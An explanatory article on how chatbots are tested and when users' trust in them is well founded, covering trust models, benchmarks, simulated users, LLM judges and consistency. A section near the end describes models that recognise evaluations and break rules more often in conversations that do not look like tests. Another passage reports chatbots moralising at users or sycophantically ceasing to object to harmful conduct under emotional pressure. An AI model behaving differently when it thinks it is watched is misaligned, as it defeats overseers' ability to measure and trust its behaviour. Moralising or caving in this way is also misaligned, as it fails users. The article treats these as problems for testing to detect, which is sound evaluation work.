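# Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Chatbots in Practice

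## What chatbot tests measure and when trust is well founded

A chatbot is software that people converse with in text or speech. The earliest chatbots, in the 1960s, matched keywords in the user's message to prewritten replies. Most current ones run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and generates a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Banks, shops, hospitals and public offices use chatbots to deal with the public, and people use general-purpose ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for study, work and personal advice. Companies and researchers test these systems to find out whether they work, whether they satisfy users, and what unintended effects they have on people and society. How far a user can justifiably trust a chatbot depends a good deal on what conclusions those tests can support.

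*Evaluating Chatbots to Promote Users' Trust* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which a student asked ChatGPT for the capitals of US states. ChatGPT named the right capitals, but the rest of the reply varied with the user's name. A simple rule-based bot gave stable answers.

The variation hardly matters to a student who only needs the capital of Alabama, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the chatbot will do next time, or whether people with some names get a fuller explanation than others. An accuracy score would not show either, because it measures only whether the chatbot gives the right capital. A single exchange per name would not show whether the name caused the difference, since an LLM may also word its reply differently when the same person asks twice. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such experiments several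 times.

### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

A rule-based chatbot compares the user's words with patterns that its developer wrote, selects one request (say, "capital of a state", with Alabama as the state) and returns the text that the developer attached to that request. In *Lighthouse*, a paper on a chatbot for South Carolina's civil rights archives, Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026) call such systems "answer-closed", meaning that people have written, vetted or configured the possible outputs before release. A tester can in principle read all of these outputs, but still has to check whether the program picks the right one and what happens when a user asks something that nobody foresaw.

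An LLM uses everything in the conversation so far to compute a probability for each piece of text (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the conversation and repeats the process until the reply ends. If the conversation includes the user's name, the name is part of the input to every one of those calculations, so it can change the wording of a reply even when it is irrelevant. The random draw also makes replies vary. Developers can reduce the randomness, but Aydin and colleagues note that LLMs have proved non-deterministic even under settings that should make them give the same reply to the same input.

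A chatbot also has too many possible replies for a tester to check them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, a reply only twenty pieces long has 50,000²⁰ possible forms, roughly 10⁹⁴. Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to read. Srivastava and colleagues, who model a chatbot as a dynamical system that moves from one reply to the next, treat the set of LLM replies as infinite. So the tester has to take a sample and use it to draw conclusions about the replies nobody has seen.

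The rule-based bot's stability comes with narrow coverage. The Lighthouse chatbot combines a rule-based component with an LLM component. In Aydin and colleagues' example, the LLM component can give an exact answer but cites no sources, while the rule-based component gives an expert-vetted answer with citations, but only if the experts anticipated the question. The designers want the system to learn when to use each component, based on the benefit and risk of the conversation.

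### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A rule-based bot with the wrong city in its table will name the wrong city every time, so users need more than stability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) make a similar point about people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees keep it to themselves because they can predict the punishment. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control that party.

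"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" traces trustworthiness to three characteristics. Ability is competence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company may damage a career.

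Ability applies easily to chatbots, and it is still specific to a domain, since a chatbot that knows its capitals may get a drug dose wrong. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply because software has no wishes, and Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for a party whom others perceive as acting with volition. A tester can still examine behaviour, such as whether the replies serve the user when the user's interests conflict with the company's, or whether the system handles personal data by rules the user would accept. Trustworthiness is then a property of the chatbot, namely the extent to which it is competent and reliable and acts in the user's interest in a given use.

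*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with autopilots and other automated systems, places trust earlier in the sequence from belief to behaviour than the 1995 paper does. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which may or may not lead to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or acting on what the chatbot says. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill all affect whether the intention leads to reliance. People may rely on a chatbot without trusting it, for example because the telephone line has closed for the night, or trust it and still check what it says.

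A recent survey suggests that trusting a chatbot can be only loosely related to checking its answers. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trust the answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. About 37% agreed that they trust the answers, and 67% that they check. The correlation between the two responses was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Excluding five people who had ticked the same option throughout changed the correlation to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so trusting users may check slightly less. Either way, nobody could tell from these trust scores who checks. The respondents were mostly students, largely in technical fields, and Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each.

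People have long trusted other kinds of automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. With chatbots, the corresponding errors are overreliance (accepting wrong answers) and underreliance (rejecting right ones). Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

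| | User trusts the chatbot | User distrusts the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot is trustworthy for this use** | The user benefits from right answers | Underreliance: the user rejects right answers |
| **Chatbot is not trustworthy for this use** | Overreliance: the user acts on wrong answers | The user avoids harm and looks elsewhere |

Anything that only raises trust leads users to accept more answers, which helps when the answers are right and does harm when they are wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a user accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. She has made 70 good decisions, counting the 10 wrong answers she rejected. If a friendlier tone persuades her to accept ten more answers of each kind, she trusts the chatbot more but still makes 70 good decisions, because she now accepts every wrong answer. If the designer instead marks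 doubtful answers, and she accepts 75 right ones and 5 wrong ones, she makes 90 good decisions. A company that counted acceptances would still choose the friendlier tone, because she accepts 90 answers with it and only 80 when doubtful answers are marked.

Lee and See describe two further properties of trust that matter for chatbots because their abilities are so uneven. Trust has good resolution when large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. A user might trust a chatbot about the right amount on average and still trust it too much on arithmetic and too little on geography.

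The left-hand cell of the upper row also includes both warranted and unwarranted trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated thing it should do, if it can keep that contract. They call a user's trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a system because of its polished interface. Well-funded products often have both a good interface and a good model, so this trust may never lead to disappointment. It is still unwarranted, because the user would trust the system just as much if the model got worse. Citations can also create unwarranted trust. Aydin and colleagues refer to earlier research in which even random citations significantly increased users' trust in a chatbot's output.

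This definition leads to an experiment in which the tester measures users' trust, changes the system's real quality (by handicapping it, say, or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Users must have something to lose, a condition many studies fail to meet. According to Jacovi and colleagues, asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

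Well-founded trust matches the chatbot's trustworthiness and rests on evidence of it. Most users cannot inspect a model and see only a small part of its output, so much of their evidence must come from other people's tests. Jacovi and colleagues describe this kind of trust as, in essence, "trust in the evaluation scheme". It is well founded only if the test questions resemble the ones users will later ask, if that resemblance lasts, and if the score measures the quality that matters. A perfect score on questions about the fifty state capitals is good evidence about a chatbot's answers on state capitals, weak evidence about its answers on tax law, and no evidence about whether its explanations are equally good for every user.

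All this assumes that somebody can tell which answers are right, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many decisions nobody can. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks a decision tool for advice. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. Distance was a poor guide to what the hiker needed. Benk and Sokol argue that matching trust to trustworthiness suits "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, but fails in "large-world" ones, where even the goals may be unclear. A system may also change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice.

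The objection seems right about tests that mark personal advice as correct or incorrect when no one knows the correct answer. But a tester can check without an answer key whether a chatbot reverses its advice when the user rewords the question, or whether it cites a source that does not exist. Failing such checks is a reason for distrust even in a large-world problem, though passing them does not make the advice good.

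### What the tests measure, and for whom

Srivastava and colleagues group the concerns behind chatbot testing into performance, user satisfaction and long-term unintended consequences for society. Performance covers whether the chatbot gives correct information and completes the task. Satisfaction is the user's own judgment, which may be favorable for reasons unrelated to correctness. The unintended consequences affect people and institutions later, so testing single replies will not reveal them. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot, then had to take it offline after users reported harmful advice, a problem that counting how many callers got a quick reply would not have revealed.

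Which of these gets measured depends on who is evaluating the chatbot. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish developers, the businesses that deploy chatbots, customers and, where relevant, regulators. They consider customers' trust the most important, and base it on accurate and current information, robust and safe operation that does not put user data at risk, and open, personable and quick communication. The table lists these alongside the measures that the other parties have reason to want, given their roles.

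| Party | Main interest | What it wants measured |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and providers | A system that they can repair and improve | Scores on test questions; faults that they can reproduce |
| Businesses | Cheaper service without loss of customers | Requests completed without a human agent; customers who stay or leave |
| Customers | Help that is correct, safe and easy to get | Accuracy; protection of their data; clarity and speed of replies |
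| Regulators | Protection of the public in proportion to risk | Harmful replies; data protection; unequal treatment of groups |

Chatbot RESET, a healthcare framework launched in late 2020, grades its recommendations as optional, suggested or required according to the risk to the patient.

These interests can conflict. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt on chatbots that had solved customers' problems. For highly critical services, telling customers that they were dealing with a chatbot lowered their trust and made them harder to retain. A business that tracks retention therefore has a reason not to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, even though they need to know this to judge what they are trusting.

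Srivastava and colleagues also identify five gaps in how people test chatbots:

- Testing lacks rigour, because developers and businesses often pursue their own narrow metrics and no common framework guarantees any degree of trust.
- Faults are hard to reproduce, because deployed chatbots change with use and over time, while developers need to see a fault again in order to fix it.
- Long-term effects go unexamined, so that a business may save on staff at first and later lose customers who thought the service poor.
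- Users often receive a chatbot without any account of its weaknesses or of how uncertain its output is, a lack that the 2023 paper proposes to remedy with trust certificates.
- Chatbots deal with people of different backgrounds and skills, and testers need to check that they work for all of them.

Closing the gap about long-term effects requires both longer studies and better methods. Suppose a bank introduces a chatbot in January, and monthly complaints fall from 40 per thousand customers to 30 by June. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the chatbot. But the bank may also have cut its fees in March, January may always be a bad month, and the angriest customers may have left. A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that later differences can be attributed to the condition. The bank would give the chatbot to a random half of its customers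 (the treatment group) and keep the old service for the rest (the control group) over the same months. The fee cut and the season would then affect both groups alike. If complaints fall to 30 per thousand in the treatment group and 32 in the control group, the estimated effect is 2 per thousand, and the other 8 had other causes. Chance alone can still make the groups differ, so the estimate needs a margin of error, which halves when the number of customers quadruples. Web companies run many quick trials like this, called A/B tests, and Srivastava and colleagues want trials of chatbots' effects on users to become routine. Even a randomised trial must run long enough to measure long-term effects, and six months of complaints will not show how many customers leave in the second year.

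## Scripted tests and benchmarks before release

A trial of long-term effects can begin only once customers are using the chatbot. Before that, developers depend on tests that take minutes and that they can repeat after every change. The oldest of these tests come from ordinary software engineering.

### One chatbot and five kinds of software test

Suppose a customer writes to a shoe shop's returns chatbot, "These boots are too small. Order 4471. Can I send them back?" In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a review of 122 studies, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) describe the traditional design of such a bot. One module works out what the customer wants, a dialogue manager keeps track of the conversation and selects a response, and a third module puts it into words.

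Srivastava and colleagues advise developers to test throughout development. A unit test covers one module on its own. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, the developer might test the date rule with one order that arrived 30 days ago and another that arrived 31 days ago. An integration test checks that the modules work together. If the first module passes on the order number as text but the dialogue manager requires a number, the bot fails even though both modules pass their unit tests. In a system test, a script runs the whole conversation with the databases connected, and the developer checks that they now contain exactly one return for order 4471. A load test runs thousands of conversations at once, as might happen on the first working day after Christmas. In an acceptance test, the shop checks the bot against the requirements it set at the start.

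All of these except the load test need an expected result to compare with the actual one. For question answering, Srivastava and colleagues define this comparison formally. The developer has a database of questions and answers. A dialogue is correct if, whenever the user's message is within a distance δ of a stored question, the reply is within δ of the stored answer. It is strictly correct if δ = 0, so the chatbot returns exactly the stored answer. A rule-based bot can meet the strict standard because it copies its answers.

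An LLM writes each reply afresh. If the stored answer is "You can return the boots until 14 March", an LLM might write "No problem, send them back any time up to the 14th of March", which is correct but shares few words with the stored answer. It might also write "You can return the boots until 14 May", which differs by only one word but could cost the customer the price of the boots. A test that only compares words would reject the correct reply and accept the wrong one. The developer needs to measure how close the replies are in meaning, and no simple formula does that.

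Unit tests are also less useful now, because a single model may do the work of all three modules. A new instruction that fixes the replies about returns can change the replies about deliveries, so the developer has to rerun all the tests after each change. The methods that have replaced the answer key compare replies with one another, check what the bot did instead of what it wrote, or have another model grade the replies.

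### Paired prompts and the coverage of user groups

Even without knowing the ideal reply, a tester can say that it should not depend on the customer's name. In the state-capitals trial that Srivastava and colleagues describe, ChatGPT offered to talk about civil rights when the user had a name commonly associated with African Americans. No answer key would have contained that offer, but a tester can notice it by comparing the reply with the one another user got to the same question.

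To run such a test properly, the tester writes requests with a blank for the name, fills it with names from two groups, and sends each version in a fresh conversation. She decides beforehand what to compare, for instance whether the reply offers a voucher or adds something the customer did not ask for. An LLM's replies vary even when the request is identical, so a difference within one pair means little. Suppose the shoe shop sends 100 requests per group, and the bot offers a voucher 30 times to one group and 24 times to the other. The difference is 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 requests per group and the same percentages, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

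Testing dialect and language takes more care, because the tester has to rewrite the whole request, which may change its meaning, and an imitation of a dialect may not resemble what its speakers type. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) instead recruited real speakers to complete set tasks, such as changing an order, by chatting with a shop's customer-service bot. The bot completed 50.6% of the tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. They found no statistically significant differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and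 Nigeria.

The bot ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so the percentages don't show how current chatbots perform. But the gap is large enough to justify testing with real speakers. A paired test changes only the wording, so it can show that the wording caused a difference. It leaves out other differences between users, such as how they respond when the bot misunderstands them. A study of real speakers includes those differences but cannot easily separate their effects. The shop would want the human study to find out who gets worse service and the paired test to work out why.

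### Simulated users

A return may take ten messages, and testers can't write the customer's side in advance when it depends on the bot's replies. They therefore have another LLM play the customer. Its instructions contain a goal (exchange the boots for a larger size, or get a refund if the shop has none), the facts it may reveal, and sometimes a manner of speaking. The two models talk until the simulated customer is finished or the conversation reaches a limit.

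τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, works like this. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule.) The bot succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the expected state and its replies contain certain required pieces of information, such as a price. Most of the wording no longer matters, so this scoring avoids much of the trouble with answer keys, but the score now depends on the simulated customer too. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the bot and changed only the model that played the customer, the success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

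They also compared simulated customers with American participants on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the bot had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Luck may explain part of the first gap, since a bot that succeeds a fifth of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in three. Luck explains the second gap less well, but both figures are imprecise because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

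Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, wrote in a uniform style and stayed cooperative. When the bot made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Because the simulated customers were easier to deal with, the bot succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave higher ratings, with GPT-5.1's overall scores exceeding people's by 18% of the rating scale. Using a more capable model to play the customer did not reliably help.

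There is no settled way to measure how realistic a simulated user is. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, reports that an LLM judge rates the behaviour of some as realistic even though they differ from people in the range of words they use.

One response is to make the simulated customers difficult on purpose. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents RUT-Bench, which has 234 basic tasks, each with one version for an ideal user and six for difficult ones. The table gives the average success rates of the five proprietary models in the paper's main comparison, with examples from the shoe shop.

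| User behaviour | Example | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | "Please return order 4471, the boots, and refund my card." | 42.9% |
| Changing goals | Asks about sandals halfway through the return | 39.3% |
| Impatience or hostility | "Third time I'm asking. Are you useless?" | 38.1% |
| Too much information | Describes the whole holiday the boots were for | 35.9% |
| Contradictory demands | Wants a refund and wants to keep the boots | 33.7% |
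| Invented details | Quotes a "premium return code" that does not exist | 31.8% |
| Missing details | "Send them back." | 23.5% |

The best of the 19 models, GPT-5.4, completed 37.3% of all tasks. That figure gives equal weight to the seven kinds of user, but when Yang and colleagues had an LLM classify 1,000 real conversations, it put only 22.6% of them across the six inconvenient groups. Weighting GPT-5.4's results by that share gives a success rate of roughly 40 to 42%, slightly below its 44.0% with ideal users. Most of its failures therefore have a cause other than inconvenient users. In the four models whose failures Yang and colleagues examined, the most common cause was calling tools in the wrong order, for example changing a record before looking it up, which RUT-Bench counts as a failure.

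Missing details hurt performance most, but the scoring may be too strict here. Yang and colleagues generate the user's messages before the test, and the bot is supposed to recover the missing information from the context. A bot that asks "Which order do you mean?" may get no useful answer and lose the point, though many shops would prefer that question to a guess.

Simulated users can also test how a chatbot responds to emotional pressure without distressing real people. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from 298 ethically difficult dialogues, giving each a background, an attitude and a motive. The users moved from mild confusion to blame, then open challenge, and finally weary detachment. Chatbots became more likely to fail as the emotion rose, either moralising at the user or sympathising so much that they stopped objecting to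 harmful conduct. A single opening message would not have produced these failures. The researchers did not set out to copy real users faithfully, so the failure rate does not show how often chatbots fail this way in ordinary use.

### LLM judges

Testers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the chatbot's answers, for qualities that a database check cannot measure, such as whether an explanation was clear or whether the bot was rude to an angry customer. The tester first writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each possible score. One criterion for the shoe shop might be "gives the correct last day for the return", and another "adds nothing that the returns policy does not contain". The judge receives the conversation, the rubric and whatever it needs to check the facts, and returns a score for each criterion. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a paper on a chatbot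 that answers students' questions about policy, the judge gave 0 to 2 points. It received the same policy passages as the chatbot, and its instructions included three scored examples.

People then have to check the judge by scoring a sample of the same answers with the same rubric, ideally without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the judge scored it. The simplest comparison is how often their scores agree, but it can mislead. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which tests how models set up risk predictions, included a check of whether responses described the work accurately. The judge agreed with the human labels on 102 of 105 responses, or 97%, but it had passed every response, including the three that people had labeled inaccurate.

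Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, then κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here a judge that passes everything would agree with the human labels on 102 of 105 responses by chance alone, so *p* and *c* are both 0.97 and κ is 0.

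Judges often do much better than that. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values between 0.59 and 0.88 in ten studies, with a median of 0.78. These values can be compared with how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the judge decided whether a reply broke a given rule, κ was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. The gap was wider in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which used open-ended answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. There the judge scored 0.64 and 0.69 against two human markers, who scored 0.82 against each other. *LexRubric* (2026) reports 79% agreement with legal experts and a κ of 0.59.

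Agreement depends heavily on the criterion. For the student policy chatbot, κ was 0.40 on whether an answer kept to its sources and only 0.14 on whether it was correct. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had a judge and three people score work that participants produced with AI help. The correlation between the judge's scores and the people's average was 0.58 for images, but 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. Results also may not carry over to different material. The healthcare review describes a judge whose κ fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the medical concepts it had to validate.

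The judges often err towards leniency. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* gave higher marks for correctness than people did, by 0.2 on the two-point scale, and the one in *BLUEX v2* most often erred by accepting answers that the human markers rejected. *BLUEX v2* calls leniency the preferable bias for a benchmark that ranks models, but it is worse than strictness for a shop deciding whether to release a bot, because it lets wrong answers through.

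An automated judge can flag about the right number of replies and still miss many of the faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and the judge catches 30 of them but also rejects 19 good ones. Its total of 49 is close to the true number, but a developer who fixed only those 49 replies would leave 20 errors in place. Developers should therefore have people read some of the replies that the judge passed, and count missed errors separately from false alarms.

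### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

The next problem with these scores is construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many also used questions chosen because they were readily available. For instance, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators has numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it does not predict how a model handles numbers that are harder to work with.

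Comparing tests with one another can provide evidence of their validity. Tests of the same quality should rank models in much the same order, and tests of different qualities should agree less. To check this, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. For refusal of harmful requests, bias and detection of unsafe content, benchmarks for the same quality often agreed weakly or not at all on how models ranked. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, although the two groups are meant to measure different qualities.

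Desai and colleagues note that weak agreement among bias benchmarks does not prove that any one of them is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. Their analysis of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is stronger evidence of a problem. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias measure in recent commercial releases. A company could therefore honestly publish a better bias score for a model that had mainly improved at reading comprehension.

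The scoring method also affected how benchmarks ranked models. Two benchmarks that both used an LLM judge tended to rank models similarly regardless of what they were meant to measure, and sharing a judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. Such benchmarks may therefore partly measure how well a model's style suits LLM judges.

A shop's own tests can also leave out the rules that customers are most likely to run into. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) proposes a framework from IBM Research for examining the tests before anyone runs a chatbot on them. To measure consistency, an LLM judge scores each task from 1 to 10 on how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request, and again on how well it fits the company's policy. Complexity is the average number of policy rules that the customer's requests would break. Coverage is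 the share of rules that requests in at least three tasks would break. If the shoe shop refuses to take back worn shoes and no test customer tries to return a worn pair, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the chatbot follows that rule.

The researchers applied the framework to the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a hand-written, corrected successor to τ-bench. Depending on the judge, coverage was 31% or 46%, and the average task broke only 0.38 or 0.60 rules. The consistency scores were also low, between 3.5 and 5.3, but part of the shortfall is harmless. The tasks usually specify only the final outcome, and the judge deducts points for steps that the policy requires but the task does not list.

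The framework has the same weaknesses as its judges. Koren and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with one person's ratings of 50 tasks and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.67. Agreement was best on the number of broken rules, so readers can trust the complexity and coverage figures more than the consistency scores. A shop would get the most from the framework by finding the rules that no test covers and writing tests in which customers break them.

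### What benchmarks are good for

These tests have serious defects, but the alternatives take longer. Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues each needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, whereas a simulator can run hundreds of conversations overnight after every change to the bot. Developers can also store a conversation that exposed a fault and replay it on the repaired bot, which helps with the reproducibility gap that Srivastava and colleagues identified. A common set of tasks also lets developers compare competing models under the same conditions, as RUT-Bench did with 19 models.

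Even a heavily biased test can show which of two versions of a bot is better. If simulated customers are too easy on both the old version and the new one, the better version may still score higher. But the comparison fails when the versions differ only in something the test leaves out. If the new version is better at handling vague requests but the simulated customers are never vague, its score will not improve, and the developer may discard the improvement.

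Contamination, where a public benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, does more damage to comparisons because the model can score well from memory. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compare this to a student having seen the answer key in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where models did markedly worse on new questions of a similar kind. They advise benchmark makers to test for contamination and keep some questions secret. The shoe shop's own 200 test conversations are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but a developer who keeps adjusting the bot until it passes them will have fitted it to those conversations. Testing it on a separate set that the developer never sees would give a fairer result.

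Perrett and colleagues also object that most benchmarks count errors without considering how serious they are. They gave one model, since superseded, the same data-analysis task 20 times. Three of its programs failed to run, eight did about as well as middling human experts, and two gave estimates that were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Repeating a task shows how much a model's attempts vary, but the scoring must also account for the size of the errors. If a shoe shop's chatbot gives the wrong closing time or refunds an order twice, either counts as one mistake. Before testing, the shop should decide which mistakes would stop the release, however rare they are.

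### Models that recognise a test

Test conversations often contain many signs that they are tests, and these can affect an LLM's replies, just as a user's name can. For example, Koren and colleagues include an automatically generated airline task in which a customer called john_doe_8923 wants to cancel flight F12345. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues describe may also reveal the test, because they are polite and uniform.

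A model can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use without anything like a wish to deceive. Developers train models on many artificial exercises and reward careful replies, so a model may learn to be more careful when a prompt resembles an exercise. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, have recorded signs that recent models can recognise evaluations.

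More testing of the same kind does not help. Suppose the shoe-shop bot grants forbidden refunds in 1% of conversations that look like tests and 4% of those that do not. If every conversation before release looks like a test, the estimate will settle at 1%, and a larger sample will only make the shop more confident in the wrong number.

A paired test can detect some of this. The tester sends the same request twice, once with tidy invented details and once with the misspellings and odd order numbers of a real customer, and repeats this over many requests. If the bot breaks the refund policy more often in the second version, its behaviour depends on how artificial the request looks, or perhaps on the misspellings themselves. The tester can vary the misspellings separately to check. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the bot may recognise both versions as tests. Past messages from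 real customers, with names removed and permission obtained, are harder to recognise as tests. The shop can also compare the rate of forbidden refunds in its tests with the rate in the first weeks of live service.

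## Repeated questions and the statistics of reliability

To compare the rate of forbidden refunds before and after release, the shoe shop has to send its bot the same kinds of request many times. A single correct reply shows that the bot can get the answer right. How well it predicts the next reply depends on whether the bot errs at random or always on the same questions.

Suppose two bots each answer 90% of questions correctly on average. The erratic bot has a 90% chance of being right on every question. The consistent bot is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest. A tester who picks a question at random and asks it once cannot tell the bots apart. If she asks it five times, the erratic bot gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The consistent bot does so 90% of the time, because its five answers are either all right or all wrong, depending on the question.

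After those five correct answers, the consistent bot will certainly get the same question right a sixth time, while the erratic one still has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. On a new question, each bot has a 90% chance of being right.

Asking again exposes only the erratic bot's errors. When the erratic bot is wrong, a second attempt will be right nine times in ten, and the user will see that the two answers conflict. The consistent bot repeats its wrong answer, so a careful user who asks twice becomes more confident in it. Developers sometimes have software ask a model several times and return the most common answer. With five attempts, this would raise the erratic bot's accuracy to 99% and leave the consistent bot's at 90%.

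Real systems fall somewhere between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving the same tasks. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Mehta in which an LLM agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. The score would have fallen below 2% if the agent had independently had a 60% chance of success on every task in each run, and would have stayed at 60% if it had always solved the same tasks.

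### Measuring consistency

A chatbot is consistent if it gives materially the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. The simplest way to measure this is to repeat one prompt. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes sending each prompt in a data-science set about 100 times under the same conditions, then recording how often the model completed the task, got it right and wrote code that ran. If 90 of 100 repeats succeed, the margin of error on the success rate is about 6 percentage points.

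Customers rarely repeat each other word for word, so testers also need to reword the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a model write several versions of factual and mathematical questions, and discarded those that two automatic checks found to differ in meaning. They then ran 13 models on settings meant to remove the random draw, and calculated several figures:

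- the share of questions that a model gets right in the original wording, which is ordinary accuracy;
- the share that it gets right in at least one wording;
- the share that it gets right in every wording;
- the mismatch rate, which is how often the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings.

Ordinary accuracy scores did not show most of the inconsistency. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when each question received its most common grade. The two grades differed on 16.5% of the questions, but nearly as many answers got worse as improved, so the overall score barely changed. Across all models and question sets, the mismatch rate reached 23%.

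Some of this inconsistency may come from the test. When people checked about 1,250 of the reworded pairs, they agreed that the two versions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few rewordings probably did change the right answer. The models are also old, and the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1. A more recent test combines rewording with repetition and includes current models.

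### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind launched this test on 24 November 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that need no expert knowledge. One pairs a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, layout or other details but require the same skill. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original.

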